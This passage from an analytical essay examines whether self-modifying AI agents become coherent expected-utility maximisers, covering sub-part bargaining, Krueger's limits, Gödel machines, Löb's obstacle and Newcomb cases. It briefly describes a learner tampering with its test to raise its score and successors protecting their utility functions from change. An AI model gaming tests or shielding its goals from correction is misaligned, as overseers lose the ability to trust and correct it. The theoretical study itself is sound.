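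A program that can edit its own code has the simpler option of deleting the vetoes. People who want to bind their later selves must use clumsier methods. Groups and organisms have their own methods. *Coopetition in Biology, Economics and AI* (2009), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, gives examples such as the immune system, which restrains cancer, and the courts, which restrain criminals.

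The parts also need foresight, which John and David oddly have only some of the time. They plan ahead when they sign the contract, but while trading they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They point out that it makes sense if the foresight came from outside, such as from a designer or evolution. But then the system was also reformed from outside, so it isn't an example of self-modification.

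If the parts do plan ahead while trading, the contract gets harder to write. A mushroom pizza is worth having if many vegetarians are offering sausage for it, but it is worth less if there are few vegetarians or time is running out. A fixed ranking of pizzas would no longer be enough, so the parts would have to agree on a policy for changing circumstances.

A sub-part may also do better by seizing control than by bargaining. In the earlier case where the two kinds of upgrade are equally common, if the chess part could delete the other part's veto and keep its own, the program would accept only chess upgrades. The chess part would average 1.5 extra wins per upgrade offered, compared with one under the bargain, and the checkers part would lose half a win. The chess part would therefore gain from a takeover unless carrying it out lost it more than half a win per upgrade offered. If each part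 were equally likely to win a struggle for control, both could expect only (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 extra wins per upgrade offered, and both would prefer the bargain. So a bargain is most likely when the parts are evenly matched, or when none of them can edit the others.

After a takeover, the program would coherently maximise chess wins, and nobody could use it as a money pump. By the expected-utility standard, it would be as rational as a program whose parts had bargained, but the checkers part would be worse off than during the stalemate. Both a takeover and a bargain can therefore resolve internal conflict and make an agent coherent, but only the bargain is a change that every part of the old agent would have approved.

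Parts can fail to reach a deal that would help them all, even when they are evenly matched. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the parts will find some deal that leaves no gains unused, but they admit that bargaining could break down. A comment under *Why Not Subagents?* accepts this assumption but asks for a more constructive version of it. One obstacle is that every part has a reason to bluff. If the checkers part can convince the chess part that an upgrade would lose checkers two wins instead of one, it can hold out for better terms, and both parts may hold out too long to reach a deal.

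### Parts that disagree about the facts

So far the parts have wanted different things but shared beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players with different beliefs and different utility functions who build a machine to act for both. He asks what the machine must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would give one player more expected utility without giving the other less.

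Grace's couple in the parked car, undecided between the mountain and the sea, can illustrate his answer. Suppose the mountain is worth 10 to her and nothing to him, the sea is worth 10 to him and nothing to her, and a lake in the hills is worth 6 to each. If they give their wishes equal weight, they will choose the lake, because its total value is 12 and each of the other two totals 10.

They also disagree about tonight's football match, which can't end in a draw. She gives the home team an 80% chance of winning, and he gives it 20%. So they could agree to go to the mountain if the home team wins and to the sea if it loses. Each then expects 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is better than the lake.

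No fixed pair of weights would lead to this plan. Let her weight be w and his be v. Choosing the mountain over the lake after a home win requires 10w to be at least 6w + 6v, so w must be at least 1.5 times v. Choosing the sea over the lake after a home defeat requires v to be at least 1.5 times w. Positive weights can't satisfy both conditions.

The weights have to move. When the couple make their plan, she values it by adding up what she would get after each result, multiplied by the probability that she gives to that result. He does the same with his own probabilities. A home win therefore counts for more in her sum than in his, and a plan that is best for both of them will favour her if it happens. Each person's weight after a series of events is proportional to

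starting weight × the probability that person's beliefs gave to those events.

After a home win, equal weights become 0.8 for her and 0.2 for him. The mountain scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, the lake 6 and the sea 2, so they go to the mountain. If they held the same opinions about a second match and the home team won again, her weight would be 16 times his. Critch derives a rule of this kind that every Pareto optimal policy must satisfy. The machine must use each player's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that player, and over time give more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

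A single utility function can describe the couple's plan, but only if it assigns mountains a higher value when the home team wins. No fixed weighted sum of the two people's original utilities can describe the plan.

The plan may not be an improvement, either. Suppose the home team's chance of winning is really 50%. Each of them can then expect only 5 from the plan, but would have got 6 from the lake. They both agreed to the plan because each thought the other was wrong about the team's chances. Sub-parts with false beliefs could likewise all agree to change to a policy that is worse for every one of them.

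Parts that disagree might do better to ask why than to bet against each other. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) points out that Bayesians who started with the same prior (their probabilities before any evidence) will come to agree once each knows what the other thinks, even if they don't exchange their evidence. He argues that any agents with a common ancestor should share a prior, and the argument seems at least as strong for the sub-parts of one agent. But Hanson's point applies only to parts that already reason well about each other's opinions, and a part that simply trusts its own forecasts would go on betting.

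### Groups that few people try to fix

Hanson's essay is mainly about a puzzle that arises because the usual arguments for being rational apply to groups as well as to individuals. A bookmaker could sell the woman in the car a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the home team wins, and sell the man a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it loses. Each expects to gain ten cents, but the bookmaker collects $1.40 and pays out only one dollar. A middleman can also profit when members of a group want different things. If a group trusts authorities who contradict each other, someone could persuade its members of anything.

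Few people worry about outsiders profiting from a group. Towns work hard to attract outside businesses that will make money from their residents. Hanson notes that such middlemen typically leave the group's members better off and also make the group behave more like a single rational agent. Once no profitable trades remain within the group, its members all value an extra unit of one good at the same amount of another. This is the balance between parts that Omohundro describes, but here outsiders produce it by "exploiting" the group. Hanson concludes that avoiding exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational. He suspects that people care so much about consistency in individuals because it is a way to show off a good mind.

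His comparison works well when the members own things separately and gain from the trades. If John has an anchovy pizza and David has a pepperoni one, a stranger who swaps them for a small fee leaves both of them happier. But no member of the fruit committee gains anything in the original money pump, where the seller takes three coins and hands back the apple. Similarly, if the couple who bet on the football share a bank account, they will be 40 cents poorer whatever happens. An agent's sub-parts usually share time, energy and memory, so they have more reason than a town's residents to object to a middleman who brings them nothing.

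Hanson is more persuasive about the obstacles to agreement. Private information, the inability to make binding promises and other transaction costs keep groups from making some deals that would benefit them. Wentworth and Lorell use the same point to challenge economists. They argue that if a market doesn't act like a single agent, its traders have left gains unclaimed, and someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts for a share of those gains. Most economists think that real markets don't act like single agents. If they are right, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to markets, a great many profitable contracts have gone unsigned even though someone could make money by arranging them.

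Conflicts between the parts of a mind may not be much easier to settle than conflicts between people. Hanson suggests that abstract communication within a brain may be little easier than communication between brains, and notes that other people often seem better than we are at spotting our inconsistencies. People also deceive themselves, sometimes because it helps them persuade others. A program that can read the code of its own sub-parts could detect bluffs and enforce promises far more easily than a brain or a market can, so its parts would probably settle many more of their conflicts.

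## The view that an agent can repair only the faults its own beliefs reveal

Sub-parts that share a mistake have no disagreement about it to bargain over. If the chess and checkers parts both rate a strong opponent as weak, the program will keep losing to him without any internal conflict. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks self-improvement may have limits of roughly this kind.

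In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger draws an analogy to the ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal larger than every finite number is ω. Nobody can count up to ω, but someone who starts there reaches ω + 1 in one step. In Krueger's picture, two agents could similarly both improve at every step and stay forever on opposite sides of a gap because they started that way.

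The analogy doesn't explain what the gap consists of. Krueger's own example is a program that learns to label pictures. Suppose some of the labels in its test are random, so that even the best guesses are right only 80% of the time. A program whose overriding goal was a high score could do better by tampering with the test until every picture was a cat, and then answering "cat". In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the chance. They may be indifferent to the gain, or their world models may leave out tampering, so that they can't weigh it as an option.

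A world model can also contain something false, and an agent may have just as much trouble noticing that.

### Why a false belief looks right from inside

Suppose an agent wants accurate beliefs and can set its own credences, the probabilities it gives to claims. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

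Suppose the agent's present credence is p and it is thinking of changing it to q. It believes that the claim is true with probability p, so it expects a loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

This expands to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent always expects to do best with the credence it already has.

Here is what happens when the agent has a credence of 0.9 in a claim that is false:

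| New credence | Loss the agent expects | Loss it would really suffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The better the edit really is, the worse it looks to the agent.

The same thing happens with practical decisions. Suppose the claim is that a bridge will hold. Crossing it saves ten coins, but a collapse would cost 50. With a credence of 0.9, the agent expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 coins by crossing. A successor with a credence of 0.5 would walk round, so the agent expects the edit to cost it four coins. It keeps its belief and crosses, the bridge collapses, and it loses 50 coins. In general, the agent can already do anything a successor with different beliefs would do, and it chooses the option that looks best by its own beliefs, so it expects no gain from changing them. The exceptions are cases where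 a belief has effects of its own, for example because someone else can read it.

An agent can spot incoherent beliefs without learning more about the world, because some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens, as *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* explains. If the fruit trader lowers the 0.7 and 0.5 in its damaged weather table to 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day, its total Brier score falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it stays dry, so the trader would make that edit. But if the real chance of rain is one in ten, 0.6 is still badly wrong, and the trader no longer faces a sure loss that would reveal the error.

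### What evidence can mend

An agent that sees no reason to change its current credences may still have a reason to change how it will respond to new evidence. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace 2006) shows that an agent expects to have the most accurate beliefs if it follows conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule. Under this rule, the agent's new credence in a claim after learning some evidence should equal its old credence in the claim given that evidence. The agent judges the rule by its original credences, so it can conclude that the rule maximises expected accuracy even if some of those credences are inaccurate.

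Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.9 in a false claim has always ignored tests. It then learns of a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. If it ignores the test, it expects a loss of 0.09. If it follows the Bayesian rule, its credence will rise to about 0.97 after a positive result and fall to about 0.69 after a negative one. Its expected loss is then about 0.075, so it has a reason to adopt the rule even though it expects the test to confirm its belief.

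Since the claim is false, most results will be negative, and each negative result divides the agent's odds on the claim by four. The odds start at 9 to 1, so the agent's credence falls to about 0.12 once it has seen three more negative results than positive ones. The agent repaired its learning rule for its own reasons, and the new rule removed a belief that the agent would have refused to edit directly. This counts in Omohundro's favour, because a small improvement that the agent can recognise leads to a larger one that it would not have recognised.

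The argument also works for actions. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents a version in which an agent chooses between updating rules by the decisions they lead to. For each possible result, the Bayesian rule leads to the action with the highest expected utility given that result. A rule's overall expected utility is the average of these expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each result, so no other rule can have a higher one.

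Evidence can change an agent's belief only if the agent has some doubt about it. If its credence is exactly 1, Bayesian updating leaves it at 1 whatever the result, and the agent expects to gain nothing from any test. The agent could also mistake an informative test for pure noise, in which case it won't give up anything to see the result.

The truth may also be missing from the possibilities the trader considers. Suppose the trader is certain that a coin lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, and considers the two equally likely, but the coin actually lands heads 90% of the time. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the trader's odds on 60% over 50% are about 1.4 million to one. It has followed the rule perfectly and become almost certain of something false. A 60% coin has less than one chance in a billion of producing so many heads, which would make most people suspicious, but the trader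 can't shift its credence to any other bias because it gave them all zero. If it had instead spread just a millionth of its credence evenly over all the other possible biases, the same tosses would have moved most of its credence to biases near 90%.

Krueger calls a short list like this a "restricted hypothesis space" and thinks a very capable agent could still have one. He points out that if agents always became more rational, such an agent would tend to lengthen its list. The coin example shows why it might not. The trader gives the missing biases a probability of zero, so it expects no benefit from adding them and will decline if doing so has any downside. Krueger's limit applies to an agent like this, but it is much less of a threat to one that reserves a little credence for possibilities it hasn't thought of.

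### The agent that is certain that 51 is prime

dxu, a commenter under Krueger's post, argues that self-modification can remove even a belief that no evidence could shift. dxu imagines an otherwise rational agent with a hard-coded certainty that 51 is prime. When the agent builds a successor, it has no motive to include this certainty in the design. Even if it wanted the successor to share the belief, it would see no need to hard-code it, because it thinks any competent reasoner will discover that 51 is prime. So it builds a competent reasoner, which can work out that 51 is 3 × 17 and therefore not prime.

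This works only if the agent doesn't foresee the result. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that 51 is prime, and tests the new design before switching over by asking it for all the prime numbers below 100. The successor correctly leaves out 51, which the agent takes for a bug. If it expected the successor to lose a 100-coin bet on the question, it would pay up to 100 coins to correct the "mistake". Omohundro expected self-improving systems to check their changes very carefully, but checking a successor against its own beliefs makes an agent more likely to pass on its errors.

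An agent will also pass on errors if it copies its beliefs to save work. A successor can easily recheck whether 51 is prime, but most knowledge of the world takes more work to relearn. If the agent with a credence of 0.9 in a false claim considers a successor that starts at 0.5, it expects the successor's loss to be 0.25 instead of 0.09, so it prefers to pass on its own credence. The mistakes most likely to survive are therefore those in beliefs that took a lot of time or evidence to form.

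The false belief can also be built into the successor's memory. Suppose the agent designs a memory that encodes each number from 0 to 50 by multiplying it by 3 and keeping the remainder after division by 51. If 51 were prime, as the agent believes, every number would give a different result, and the successor could always recover the original. But 1, 18 and 35 all become 3. Even if the successor knew that 51 isn't prime, it couldn't tell which of the three numbers it had stored.

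Dxu admits that these agents are almost fully rational, with one small fault added, and that messier agents such as humans may not behave the same way. Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case. The agent's certainty conflicts with its own multiplication table, so in principle it could find the error without learning anything new, but a false belief that a bridge is safe may not conflict with any of its other beliefs.

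Another commenter suggests that self-modification will remove some kinds of irrationality and leave others, and Krueger replies that this is the point of his analogy. In the commenter's example, an agent that always cares only about the next hour builds a successor that cares only about the first hour after its creation. The successor's goal stays fixed, so in that respect it is more consistent than its maker. But it is just as short-sighted, and ages later it might still be putting its resources into time travel and worrying that its clock was wrong.

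### Changing only what it can prove

Checking a successor against one's own beliefs carries over the errors in them. Could an agent do better by demanding a proof? Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes no change to itself without one. As *Gödel Machines* describes it, the machine starts with a program for dealing with the world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a second program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment and the utility function. It generates possible rewrites along with attempted proofs, and the machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

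utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search.

Continuing to search includes making any better rewrite the machine would find later, so a machine that switches has proved that waiting for one isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber uses this to show that each rewrite is globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of switching or of continuing to search. If a rewrite takes almost no time and makes part of the proof search twice as fast, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

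Consistent axioms can be false, so the monotone claim can fail even here, where every change is a proven improvement. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and axioms that allow a short proof that the machine should stop its lengthy preparations and start pressing. If the axioms are the same but the lever does nothing, the machine will find the same proof and turn itself into a lever-presser that earns no reward. It may also delete its proof searcher, and then it will never discover the mistake. An agent that acts on a false model in this way can harm itself more and more over time.

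The designers could use more cautious axioms, such as one stating only that the environment belongs to some large family of possibilities. That leaves the machine room to learn, but it also lets the machine prove less. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since people often adopt useful changes on much weaker evidence. More recent programs do too. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses coding agents that judge edits to their own code by benchmark scores, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also uses tests instead of proofs.

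### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even with true axioms, an agent that demands proof has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft about "tiling" agents, which build successors like themselves. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through a version of it.

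Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the agent doesn't fully trust suggests alternatives, and the agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the alternative is at least as good as the default. Call the agent's axioms and rules of proof T. The agent now wants to switch to a faster successor that works in the same way and also uses T. It would have to reason like this:

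1. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof in T that the departure is at least as good.
2. The successor is therefore safe if everything that T proves about such comparisons is true.
3. The agent accepts only proofs in T, so it must prove in T that whatever T proves is true.

The third step fails. If T could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove that "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T can also prove that 0 isn't 1, it could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which amounts to proving its own consistency. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can do that. If T does prove its own consistency, it is inconsistent and can prove anything.

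The agent might try to show something weaker, namely that a single claim S, such as "this action is at least as good as the default", is true if T proves it. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can show this only if T already proves S.

Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and we add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove S. But if T doesn't prove S, then T is consistent with "S is false", so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. T therefore rules out "S is false", so T proves S.

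So the agent can vouch only for conclusions that T already proves without assuming the successor is reliable. This defeats the purpose of building a successor, which is to find proofs that the agent hasn't found. To trust the successor in advance, the agent would need T to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the default would then be the worst policy. *Embedded Agency* states more generally that the obstacle makes it impossible for an agent to consistently trust reasoners more powerful than itself.

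Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem and a second, stranger one. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, and if they aren't, it might later "prove" that any plan is good and happen to choose the best possible one. It therefore can't prove that a rewrite would beat carrying on. This seems too sweeping for very simple rewrites. A successor that only presses a lever produces no proofs, so the machine can predict what it will do without having to trust its reasoning, and may be able to show that more preparation would waste time. The obstacle is much more serious for a successor that will go on reasoning and redesigning itself.

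### Trusting too much and too little

Löb's theorem shows that giving the agent an extra axiom stating that its successors' proofs are reliable makes the system inconsistent. The agent can also go wrong in a way that has little to do with formal logic. Suppose it only wants somebody to press a button at some point. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

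One remedy is a sequence of theories. The first, T₀, consists of the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by this argument. Each successor might be faster than the last but can prove less. If rationality has several dimensions, these rewrites improve one at the expense of another, so they don't support the claim that self-modification makes an agent steadily more rational.

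Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories in which each can prove the next reliable, so that an agent could go on rewriting itself forever. These proofs cover only certain kinds of claim, roughly those that a computer could show to be false in a finite time if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" is one, because if it were false, there would be a moment when the AI destroyed the world. "The button will get pressed eventually" is not covered, since no amount of waiting can refute it. An agent that gives rewards less weight the further off they are can put its comparisons between actions into the required form, as long as its utilities are computable. Fallenstein and Soares still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

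Krueger thinks his analogy might be stronger than it seems, because the trouble with tiling agents suggests that an agent may be unable to rationally endorse a fundamentally different form of reasoning. He imagined agents that could climb any finite number of levels, but an agent that relies on these proofs can't justify climbing even from T₀ to T₁.

But this limits only what an agent can prove, and most agents don't need proof. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction in its standard axioms. An agent that treats this as good evidence could approve a successor that uses the same axioms and accept a small risk of being wrong.

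Using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own reasoning, and Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox arises there in almost the same form.

A more recent attempt, *Understanding Trust* (2025), starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew its situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these agents never strictly prefer modifying themselves to the best ordinary action.

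The assumptions are strong. The environment must reward or punish the agent only for what it does, not for how it thinks. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what the choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, finds that if these estimates are off by a small amount, self-modification can look better than it should by at most that amount.

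A theorem of this kind shows that an agent sees no reason to change, which is useful to anyone who wants a safe design to stay safe. But the agent may still have faults. An updateless agent that starts with a credence of 0.9 in the unsafe bridge can satisfy the theorem's assumptions as well as one that starts with 0.1, and it will see no more reason to change.

### A causal decision theorist meets Newcomb's problem

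Some decision rules leave an agent wanting to change itself. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking both gets it an extra $1,000 either way.

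Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. It examines the agent and fills one pair of boxes on Monday, then examines the agent again and fills a second pair on Wednesday. The agent can rewrite its decision rule on Tuesday, and it will open both pairs on Thursday.

For Wednesday's boxes, the rewrite will affect the prediction. If the agent rewrites itself to take only the closed box, it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it stays as it is, it expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So it would pay up to $979,000 for this change.

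On Tuesday, the agent can't affect Monday's prediction by rewriting itself, even if the predictor foresaw the rewrite. Let x be the probability the agent assigns to Monday's closed box containing the million. If it makes itself take only that box, it expects $1,000,000 × x. If it takes both boxes, it expects $1,000,000 × x + $1,000. The rewrite would cost the agent $1,000, so it leaves itself unchanged.

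The successor therefore takes one box from Wednesday's pair and both from Monday's. On average it gets $990,000 from Wednesday's boxes and $11,000 from Monday's, whereas an agent that had always taken only the closed box would get $990,000 from each pair. The successor has no reason to change further, because it still calculates that taking only the closed box from Monday's pair would lose it $1,000.

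*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use causal decision theory would soon modify itself to stop using it. That is true for predictions made after the change, but the agent would go on choosing as before when the prediction was made earlier. Krueger similarly says that a causal decision theorist "wants" to adopt updateless decision theory (UDT) but can't fully do so because, as the researcher Jessica Taylor explained to him, "you have to have been UDT all along".

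Whether the agent has failed to correct a fault depends on who is right about Newcomb's problem. Defenders of causal decision theory think that taking both of Monday's boxes is rational and that the predictor rewards a different kind of agent. On their view, the agent had nothing to repair, and on Tuesday it just found an effective way to influence a prediction. Demski and colleagues think that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another one. Dxu finds such a theory at least odd. But even if the agent should take one box on both occasions, its own reasoning can't lead it to do so, because it judges each possible rewrite by causal decision theory, and by that standard taking only one of Monday's boxes is always a mistake.

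### Changes that the agent didn't choose

An agent can sometimes get past a limit without deciding to. Krueger recalls a learning agent that had no memory but learned to store information in its surroundings, and a commenter remembers a simulated robot that used the position of its arms in the same way. Ordinary training rewarded behaviour that happened to work as a memory, so neither agent had to examine its own design and conclude that it needed one.

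Krueger also expects that random changes, followed by something like natural selection, may push AI systems across boundaries they would never choose to cross. Suppose a copying error turns one causal decision theorist in a thousand into an agent that always takes only the closed box. If agents can spend their winnings on copies of themselves, the altered ones will soon outnumber the rest, even though none of the originals would have approved applying the change to predictions already made.

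Accidents can also have the opposite effect. A copying error could raise an agent's credence in a false claim from 0.9 to 1, and the agent would then expect to gain nothing from looking at the evidence again.

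## The view that some agents have no reason to become expected-utility maximisers

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, that an agent may know exactly where it departs from expected utility and still decide to stay as it is. They split Omohundro's thesis into a weak version, that an ordinary AI design could end up replacing its goals with a utility function, and a strong version, that it very probably would. They think the weak version is almost certainly true, but that the strong version needs further assumptions, including that the benefits of being harder to exploit outweigh the drawbacks of becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

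### When reform costs too much

Omohundro himself accepted that agents lack the resources to be fully rational, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point. Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that an agent can get only part of the benefit of becoming rational.

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit a year because others exploit its preferences, and it could stop this by spending 25 units on a reform. If it has ten years left, the reform would save only 10 units, so it should put up with the losses. If it has a hundred years left, the reform would save 100 units and is worthwhile. The break-even point is 25 years, or 50 if the same spending achieves only an approximate reform that prevents half the losses. Competition could bring the break-even point much sooner. If rivals were taking 5 units a year, a complete reform would break even in five years.

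Armstrong and his colleagues doubt that the losses would usually be large. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they don't usually keep losing money to the same blatant trick. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would be under little pressure to change. Armstrong and his colleagues also say that an expected-utility maximiser would find even small avoidable losses intolerable. That seems too strong, because even a maximiser would accept a small loss if preventing it meant losing more.

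Their most interesting objection is that an agent could lose some of its values by converting. They call expected-utility maximisers "totalitarian" because a maximiser will sacrifice anything that isn't in its utility function for the smallest gain in something that is. Imagine an agent that divides its spare time between research, helping its neighbours and looking after a garden, but has never asked itself why it gardens. When it writes down a utility function, it includes discoveries and favours but forgets the garden. Its successor will let the garden die, since it could use the time to produce slightly more discoveries or favours. The successor will also protect its utility function from change, so the mistake may be permanent.

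Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh the savings. Over a hundred years, the reform that costs 25 brings a net gain of 75. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will leave out something it values at 1,000 units, the expected loss is 100, which is more than the gain, so it should keep its old way of choosing. But the agent can fix one fault without writing down everything it values. The fruit trader can stop paying to trade in a circle without working out what it thinks about gardens. The danger of losing values is therefore a good reason to avoid a complete conversion, but a much weaker reason to avoid small repairs.

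Finally, the members of a group might all agree to forgo rationality for the sake of cohesion. Say ten traders exchange gifts every winter, and each loses 1 unit a year on presents that nobody much wants. They also trust one another enough to share tools, which is worth 5 units a year to each. They would stop sharing with anyone who began to calculate the value of every gift, so a trader who did this and stopped giving presents would save 1 unit a year and lose 5. A maximiser who understood this would keep giving presents, so the custom alone is no reason to stay irrational. The objection works only if the others can tell how a trader makes its decisions, and care about this as well as what it does.

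All these reasons for staying irrational depend on the resources the reform would take or the risks it would carry. The agent would accept a reform that took no resources, preserved all its values and didn't affect how others treated it, because it would then lose less of what it cares about. So the agent is irrational by its own standards, and stays that way because reform would take too many resources or be too dangerous.

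Other agents would refuse to become expected-utility maximisers even if the change took no effort or resources, or wouldn't care whether it happened. They may be good at following a standard of their own that differs from expected utility. The effort and resources required matter much less for these agents, because they have no fault they want to remove.

### An agent that aims for the middle

Armstrong describes one such agent in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*. Let U be a utility function and E(U) its expected value. The agent maximises f(E(U)), where f is a function that is neither wholly increasing nor wholly decreasing. One example is

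f(x) = −(x − 5)².

This agent does best when it expects exactly 5 units of U, and its score falls as its expectation moves away from 5 in either direction:

| Option | Expected U | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for certain | 0 | −25 |
| 10 for certain | 10 | −25 |
| Fair gamble between 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Become a U-maximiser that expects 9 | 9 | −16 |

The agent prefers the gamble to either of its prizes. No expected-utility maximiser would do this, whatever it valued, because the expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its best and worst prizes. Treating f(U) as the agent's real utility function doesn't explain the preference, since the gamble and both prizes would then each be worth −25. The agent prefers the gamble because it averages U first and applies f afterwards.

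This agent would refuse a free offer to turn it into a U-maximiser, since its score would fall from 0 to −16. Armstrong also shows that it might prefer circular choices to consistent ones. In his example, three actions set U to 0, 5 and 10. Somebody will remove one at random, and the agent must decide in advance which action it would take from each possible remaining pair. If it always takes the larger number, it gets 5, 10 and 10, an average of 8⅓. If it takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, its average is exactly 5.

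Of the eight such plans, the two that average 5 are both circular, like the fruit trader's preferences. The six consistent plans average 1⅔, 3⅓, 6⅔ or 8⅓. (Armstrong's own f is 1 when the expectation is between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise, but the result is the same.) The agent could also average 5 by tossing a coin in every case, but if it has to pick one of the eight plans, it will pick a circular one.

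The agent could avoid the loop by waiting to see which action is gone. It would then take 5 whenever it could, and toss a coin if only 0 and 10 were left, so that it always expected 5. This doesn't quite work if the three actions give 0, 4 and 11. When only 0 and 4 are left, the agent can't expect more than 4, so its average over the three cases is 4⅔. It would rather commit beforehand to a plan that averages 5. Armstrong says in a comment that agents of this design are highly unstable and usually turn themselves into something else very fast. So they do have reasons to modify themselves, but those reasons needn't lead them towards expected-utility maximisation.

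### After the coin lands

The fair gamble is attractive only until it resolves. Once the coin has landed, the agent knows whether it has 0 or 10, and its score is −25 either way. If someone lets it exchange its prize for another fair gamble, it will accept, and it will want to exchange the next prize too. If these offers are free and never stop, it will never keep a prize.

Now suppose there will be just one more gamble, for a fee of 1 unit. The new prizes are −1 and 9, so the agent expects 4 and its score would be −1. It will accept whether it holds 0 or 10. But before the first toss, it would prefer to keep whatever it wins, because it would then expect 5 instead of 4. It therefore has a reason to modify itself in advance to refuse the second gamble.

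Turning itself into a U-maximiser wouldn't achieve this. A U-maximiser would keep a prize of 10 but exchange a prize of 0 for the second gamble. Before the first toss, its expected U would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, but the original agent scores that prospect at −4. The original agent would do better to stay as it is, and better still to build a successor that keeps whichever prize it gets.

The agent could also refuse to look at the coin, because it still expects 5 as long as it doesn't know the result. Armstrong points out that information can never hurt an agent that can modify itself before the information arrives, because the agent could make itself ignore it. An agent that can't modify itself in time may have reason to avoid learning something, or to forget it.

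Something similar can happen to people. A comment under *There are no coherence theorems* describes a parent who has one gift and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply pick a child. Once the coin has chosen one of them, the same preference seems to give the parent a reason to toss again, and the parent might never give the gift to either child. The preference is reasonable enough, provided the parent treats the first toss as final, as a sensible parent would. Similarly, if Armstrong's agent can commit itself to a plan, it can follow its own standard without wasting anything, and it is hard to see why it should adopt another.

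Armstrong explains why somebody might want to build such an agent. A U-maximiser may choose an extreme policy with dangerous side-effects, so a designer might prefer an agent that aims for a moderate expected value of U. But that agent could reach its target by mixing an extreme policy with a useless one, as the fair gamble does with 10 and 0, so the design is a poor safety measure. The agent is still a good counterexample to the claim that every agent able to modify itself will become an expected-utility maximiser, although Omohundro claimed this only of almost all such agents.

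### Agents that settle for enough

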